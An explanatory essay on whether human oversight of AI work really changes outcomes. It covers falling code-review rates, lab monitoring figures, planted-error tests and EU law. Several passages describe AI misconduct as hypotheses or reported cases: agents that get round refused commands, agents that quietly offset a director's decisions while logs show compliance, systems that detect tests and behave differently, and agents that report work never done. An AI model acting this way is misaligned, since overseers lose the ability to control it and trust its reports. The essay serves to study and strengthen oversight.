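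Experienced users reportedly let more of the agent's actions through automatically but also interrupt it more often. Someone who supervises well could easily have both habits. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to fix a fault on a website. A new user reads every request and refuses seven, but this changes almost nothing because each time the agent finds another command that does the same thing. An experienced user doesn't approve steps individually, but after 40 steps she notices that the agent is working on the wrong page and tells it so, which changes the remaining 60.

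Users also get frequent chances to step in. According to Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, as quoted on the website Ftrain, 99.9% of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 42 minutes, and the typical turn was much shorter. But an interruption helps only if users notice what has gone wrong, and they may notice less if they have stopped reading each step.

### Twice the code and half the comments

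*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks how human review changed at a mid-sized software company that does not develop AI but gives its engineers unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for checking, and merging adds it to the shared code.

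The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

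The number of pull requests tripled, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only by half. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, it was handling about 310 by April 2026, and the next table applies these percentages to those two numbers.

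| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were still reviewing, and they commented on more pull requests than before. But nine times as many changes went through without any human looking at them, and the number approved without comment nearly tripled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

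The company's usual signs of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that got merged slipped from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. These figures would fit sound review, but they would also fit shallow review. Let b be the share of changes that are faulty, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and r the share of the remaining faults that somebody later notices and reverses. Then

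revert rate = b(1 − c)r.

The table gives three invented companies that each merge nearly all of 1,000 changes and later reverse 20 of them.

| Company | Faulty changes | Caught in review | Later noticed and reversed | Reverts | Faults left in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 100 | 60% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Shallow review, better code | 50 | 20% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Shallow review, and few people know the code | 100 | 20% | 25% | 20 | 60 |

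In the last company, people catch fewer faults before merging and notice fewer afterwards, because nobody has read the code. These two effects offset each other, so the revert rate stays the same even though the company ends up with three times as many faults. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

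Some of their results suggest that people were still paying attention. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, the AI-authored ones were as likely as the others to get a human review, got about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. Review therefore seems to have thinned across all the company's code. Reviewers had more to read and no more time, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically.

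None of this affected the chief technology officer's chosen measure, merged pull requests per engineer. If he had looked only at that number, he would have seen the company reach his target and had no reason to ask who was reading the code.

### Is human review thinning elsewhere?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. A human other than the code's author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did.

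The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Suppose nine developers each submit ten AI-written changes and colleagues review 80 per cent of them, while a tenth developer submits 210 and colleagues review half. The average review rate per developer is 77 per cent, which reflects how most of them work, but colleagues review only 59 per cent of the 300 changes the company will depend on.

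Among "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, or to 40 per cent counting only repositories that were active throughout. But their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so automation can't explain all of the difference.

Studies of other public projects have produced different results on how common unreviewed AI code is. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that in the typical project almost nothing merges unreviewed, whether people or agents wrote it. The results may differ partly because the second study calculates a rate for each project first, so that a few huge projects can't dominate.

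Projects that skip some reviews seem to choose which ones. They merged 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes. This looks like a sensible use of limited attention, provided people can tell in advance which changes are risky. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones but merged faster.

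At Anthropic, human code review has become the main constraint on speed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Suppose writing a change takes eight hours and reviewing it takes two. If AI cuts the writing to 48 minutes, the total falls to 2.8 hours, and review's share of it rises from a fifth to more than two-thirds. A review queue is a fairly good sign that people are still reading the code, but it also gives managers a strong reason to have them read less of it.

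### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

A company that lacks only time for review could hire more reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

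An AI agent adds to this difficulty. Its user has to pursue her own goal while judging each step, following the plan and foreseeing what could go wrong, and the agent produces material faster than she can read it. The researchers cite a study in which experienced developers coped by assuming that the agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they leave the developer relying on what the agent said it would do.

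The paper's evidence for the loss of skill comes mostly from outside software. It cites an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI help, early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' complaints that supervising agents is stultifying. None of this directly shows that people who supervise coding agents for a year become worse at catching the agents' mistakes. The results from He and colleagues don't show it either, because overworked reviewers would approve more changes without comment even if their skills were intact.

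Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns pages for users to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a system more simply because it offers them.

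The paper's most worrying suggestion is that approvals from tired users could affect the next version of the agent. A tired user accepts a smooth but mistaken plan that an alert user would reject. If the developer counts acceptance as success and trains on it, the agent will learn to produce plans that are easy to skim and approve. As in Christiano's stories, nobody has to intend this. The paper doesn't show that it has happened.

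The remedies it proposes include having people record their own view before they see the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and making them regularly do the work without AI. Each takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. They also conflict with what users like, since early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that don't make them think so hard.

### Choosing the goals and stopping the work

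Developers could concede most of this and still say that they are in charge. OpenAI writes that people at the company set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People can steer a great deal through these decisions while leaving the execution to others, as an architect does with builders.

This works only if the goal she chose shapes the thousands of smaller decisions that follow, and if she has good information when she chooses the next goal. In OpenAI's figures, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what agents write, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. That small fraction could still include important decisions, because a recommendation to drop a project might take 20 words, while the code for a single experiment takes thousands. The use of agents also grew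 in every other category of research, including the analysis of results, so a research director could choose every priority herself and still base each choice on an agent's reading of the last experiment.

It is unclear how long people will remain better than AI at choosing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still has large gaps. But according to The Next Web, Claude's choice of the next research step beat a human's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that if this continued, a sensible director would keep the right to choose but use it less and less.

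In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, as The Decoder describes it, people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each employee would then be responsible for as much work as 100 or 1,000 people do now. An employee who spent a full eight-hour day supervising would have less than five minutes for each person's worth of daily work in the first case, and less than 30 seconds in the second.

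The power to stop is easier to verify. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and its records show a sharp fall in computing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers being willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

However, stopping one activity can have less effect than it seems to. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. The restriction still served its purpose, which was to control where Astra ran. Someone who imposed it to slow research in general would have seen everyone comply but achieved very little. People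 apparently moved the work in this case, but agents that schedule experiments could do the same.

Somebody also has to learn that there is a reason to stop. In 2026, developers sometimes discovered what their own agents had done only afterwards. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked all their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 on to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) gives the flagged share as one or two in 1,000, so people received about one transcript in every one or two million this way. Employees also see the work of the agents they supervise. But when a problem is spread over many agents, the company's decision to stop depends heavily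 on which 50 cases the automated systems select.

### An index that AI rates

Publishing the index helps counter a false belief in human control in at least one respect. Outsiders who assumed that Anthropic's researchers did most of the research can now see a figure that contradicts them and how fast it has changed. Anthropic also admits that AI might make its systems harder for people to understand or control.

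But the company's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, as well as the lack of standard methods. The effect of rating errors depends on their direction. Write s for the true share of work that Claude leads, m for the share of such work that the rater misses, and f for the share of other work that it wrongly counts. The published figure is then

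s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f.

In February the figure was below 1 per cent. Unless Claude already led much of the work then, the false-alarm rate f must have been about 1 per cent or less, so false alarms can't explain much of August's 26 per cent. This assumes that the rater and the records stayed much the same between February and August, and a newer model might rate the same work differently. February's figure doesn't limit the miss rate m in the same way. If the rater misses half of the work that Claude leads, the true share in August was about 52 per cent.

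Undercounting the work that AI leads would make people overestimate their own part. This could happen without anyone meaning to mislead. For example, an engineer might write on Slack that she fixed a fault in the training code, when an agent found the fault, fixed it and tested the result. A rater that reads only her message would give her the credit. As agents write more of the records, the rater will also depend more on their accounts, which can be false. HurumoAI's agents, for instance, reported work that nobody had done.

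Surveying people might not be much better. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, which relied partly on a survey about how people used the company's model. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Researchers who work with agents all day may not know how much they contributed to the result.

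Anthropic also has mixed motives. It sells Claude as a capable worker, so a high figure is good advertising, but a very high one might alarm governments. Outsiders can't tell which motive matters more or repeat the ratings. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators and, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), give them access comparable to its employees'. They could rate a sample of the same work and compare their ratings with the original ones. They could also ask what the human supervisors of AL4 tasks had changed, which the levels don't record. A rise from 26 to 60 per cent would be much less worrying if supervisors still redirected a third of those tasks than if they redirected none.

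## How to find out whether a human check changes outcomes

Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb on their X-ray screens, so a record of the bags they let through shows little about whether they would catch one. Many airports therefore use a system called threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer spots it. An organisation could test the people who approve its AI systems' work in much the same way.

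### Bombs that exist only on the screen

The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the idea's basic principles to proposals about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from a European airport where a system added images of forbidden items to the scans of 2.9 per cent of bags. The data covered 728 officers and about 1.2 million planted images. An officer who suspected a forbidden item pressed a button and learned at once whether the system had planted it. If it had, she examined the scan again without the image; otherwise, the bag went for further inspection. An officer's hit rate is the share of planted images she catches, and European rules require extra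 training if it is too low.

The planted images also give officers practice. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and an officer at this airport would hardly ever see a real threat but would see about 29 planted ones in every 1,000 bags.

The airport also ran nearly 1,200 tests in which people carried real forbidden items through its checkpoints in their baggage, and officers caught 79 per cent of the items. Officers who did better on the planted images also did better on the real items. A hit rate on planted images one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise in an average officer's chance of catching a real item from about 79 to 85 per cent.

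It takes many images to compare officers fairly, because some get easier ones than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences in performance instead of chance. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

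kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 30 images, k is 0.3 and reliability falls to about 0.41, so chance would account for more than half of the differences between officers. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, and reaching that level took an average of 214 images per officer.

Officers caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, perhaps because some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of the images and judged 34 per cent unrealistic, because the image fitted badly into the scan or showed an item where no terrorist would have hidden it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. An officer could therefore get a good score partly by learning what planted images look like.

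The average hit rate at Buser's airport rose to over 90 per cent during the four years. It was impossible to tell from the data whether officers had become better at finding weapons or had just seen the same images too often. The data also contained no usable count of false alarms, so an officer who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect hit rate.

### Planting errors in an AI system's work

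Suppose a tester secretly alters 30 of the proposals that reach the bus director, for example by leaving a driver without a legally required break. If she approves all 30, her true catch rate is probably below about 10 per cent, because a director who caught one error in ten would have only about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of missing them all. The table gives the highest catch rate that would still leave at least a 5 per cent chance of catching nothing.

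| Planted errors, none caught | True catch rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

If she caught 24 of the 30, her true catch rate could be from about 60 to 90 per cent. Thirty planted errors are therefore enough to identify a check that catches almost nothing, but too few to show that a check is excellent.

They would also be enough to tell apart the three invented offices that all had an override rate of 1 per cent. The careful clerk would catch all 30 errors, the clerk who rarely looks would catch about one, and the clerk who overrides at random would probably catch none. The tester should also count how many sound proposals each clerk refuses, because a clerk who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

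At the airport's rate, planting 30 errors would take about 1,000 cases. Someone approving cases at the speed a former Cigna doctor described would get through those in under four minutes. Unlike a planted gun, which disappears from the scan, a planted refusal could reach a patient, so the tester would have to withdraw any planted error that got through before it did harm.

Making the errors realistic is harder. They should resemble the AI system's own mistakes, but testers know least about the mistakes nobody has caught. Testers could start with mistakes people have found elsewhere, such as a theme missing from a consultation summary or a report of user tests that never took place. The system under test should not choose the errors, because it might choose ones the director would easily notice.

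*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar test by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

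So even the experts left more than half of the errors uncorrected. A hospital would presumably stop using a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so these figures may not apply to rarer errors. The airport research suggests that people would catch a smaller share of rarer errors.

### A heart-sound aid that got worse

An AI system can also fail after people have come to rely on it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. They call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

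Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI aid. The researchers said the aid had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right 90, 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent of the time across four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also didn't match the audio, which gave participants a second sign that something was wrong.

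Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Half of them classified each sound before seeing the recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported that the aid had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

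The participants affected the results. In the first block, the aid alone would have been right 90 per cent of the time, so human review lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. In the other three blocks, participants did better than the aid but worse than people working without it. A hospital would have had better results from the aid alone in the first block and from unaided doctors in the other three.

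Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each correct answer was an override. Participants overrode the aid in 58 per cent of the cases in that block. This would look like very active oversight in a log, yet most participants never reported that the aid had deteriorated.

The researchers expected participants who judged each sound first to resist bad advice better, but found no overall benefit. In the last block, these participants were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested the same remedy for people who supervise AI agents. Schlicker and colleagues point out that judging first may still help people keep their skills.

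One possible reason, which the researchers offer tentatively, is that participants doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the aid. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers fell faster than trust in the aid, although their answers were about as accurate as before. Average trust across both groups fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 out of five.

The experiment was limited because the blocks always came in the same order, the decline was unusually fast, and participants knew far less about each patient than a doctor normally would, though they also had more time than they would in a clinic. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should watch for malfunctions too, because they can track patterns across many patients. For example, a month's figures might clearly show a sudden drop in the share of heart sounds that the aid classifies as abnormal,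 even if no individual doctor could see it.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people who came to rely on an AI system's direct answers became less able to spot even obvious errors. He wants governments to test whether officials can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly. Testing officials with planted errors in their first week could therefore overstate how well they will catch errors later.

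### Letting a coin decide

Planted errors only test whether the bus director notices mistakes. She might catch every one and still have no effect on the buses. To learn whether her decisions change the service, someone has to vary them and measure what happens.

Suppose she often decides whether to add an evening bus to a route for one week. The board selects 400 such decisions where either answer would be acceptable, and she settles each by coin toss. A person with no connection to the AI system then stands at a stop on the route and records whether passengers get a bus within 15 minutes. If they do in 90 per cent of the cases with an extra bus and 80 per cent of those without, her decisions affect the service passengers receive.

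The coin is necessary because she would normally add buses where waits were longest, which could make her decisions look useless or harmful. Tossing it makes the two groups alike on average. Since the board has agreed to the test, she also wouldn't have to explain refusing ten sensible proposals in a row.

She needs about 200 cases in each group to tell 90 from 80 per cent reliably. With n cases per group, the standard error of the difference between them is

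√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / n) = √(0.25 / n).

For n = 200, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Researchers usually take a difference seriously if it is at least about twice its standard error, or 7 points here. If the true difference is 10 points, the measured one will exceed 7 about four times out of five. The next table applies the same standard to other differences.

| Good outcomes in the two groups | Cases needed in each group |
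|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 |

If passengers got a bus in time in 90 per cent of cases in both groups, her effect on that rate would probably be less than about six percentage points. This could mean that the system had cancelled out her decisions, or that one extra bus makes little difference to the wait. The test is more informative when it uses decisions that would obviously change the outcome without interference.

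### Why a log of obeyed decisions isn't enough

If the agents sent all 200 extra buses but removed others from the same stops, a log would show full obedience. Someone posted at a stop would find that passengers waited just as long in both groups, though this check would cost much more than keeping a log.

Partial compensation would leave the log looking just as good as before, and it is harder to detect. If the agents offset half the effect of each decision, a difference of 10 points shrinks to 5, and the director needs about 680 cases per group instead of 200.

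Even an independent count can mislead if the system compensates somewhere else. Imagine that 20 poor districts have ten evening buses each, and coin tosses give one extra bus to ten of them. If the agents take those buses from the other ten districts, the first group ends up with 11 buses per district and the second with nine. Comparing the groups would make it look as if the director had added two buses per district, but the total is still 200. She influences which districts get the buses but not how many they get altogether.

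To test her influence over the total, she would have to toss one coin for all 20 districts and compare whole weeks. At one toss a week, 400 cases would take nearly eight years. A minister who reforms a health service once in her career couldn't run such a test. Random tests work best for small, frequent decisions, though people would most like to know whether they control the large ones.

The method also fails if the system can tell which cases are tests. It could let the director's decisions take effect in those cases and offset her decisions in all the others, and the test would wrongly show that she had full influence. This could happen without a plan to deceive her. Agents might have no reason to offset decisions that affect very little, and a test limited to low-stakes cases would include only such decisions.

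The tests may be hard to keep secret. An AI system that reads the company's messages could find the board's approval of the test. The coin tosses could also reveal it, because a director who usually adds buses to crowded routes would suddenly be adding them regardless of crowding. Some AI models recognise tests, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes said it thought it was being tested.

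The director could make the test harder for the system to detect by tossing a real coin, keeping the list of test cases on paper, and mixing those cases with ordinary decisions over several months. She could also include a few important decisions where she was undecided. Whoever counts the buses should keep the results away from the system until the test is over.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

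These duties don't apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
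| Listed in Annex III of the Act | Recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product covered by Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The rules don't apply to systems on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly, although separate terms apply to systems intended for public authorities. The Act also doesn't cover every system that could weaken human control. A program like Poland's, which affected access to public help, would probably count as high-risk, but the bus company's timetable planner and a tool that summarises consultations probably wouldn't.

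Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it doesn't require proof that their oversight changes anything. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective unless it catches errors, and could ask for a planted-error test as evidence. Technical standards might eventually call for such a test. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month).

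Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to make sure their overseers have the necessary competence. But competence and formal powers don't guarantee effective oversight. In the heart-sound experiment, participants had medical training, information about the aid's accuracy, and the freedom to reject every recommendation, yet most didn't report that the aid had stopped working.

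In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice examined who really makes a decision when a lender uses a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision.

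The court ruled that the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led to refusal. If the court had counted only the lender's decision, the applicant would have had trouble getting an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered whether the score had real authority, even though the lender had formal authority.

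This comes closer to testing effect than Article 14 does, but it measures the score's influence on the lender rather than the lender's influence on the outcome. The court also didn't require an experiment or set a threshold for drawing strongly on a score. A lender that almost always follows the score may be neglecting its job, or it may have checked each case and found that the score was right. We can't tell which from the refusal rate, for the same reason we can't tell from an override rate.

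When EU law allows an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person has a right to human intervention. A lender could provide this by having an employee review each disputed refusal, and each of those files would then contain a human decision. To find out whether the reviews change outcomes, the lender could add files with deliberately wrong scores to the employee's pile and count how many she corrects.
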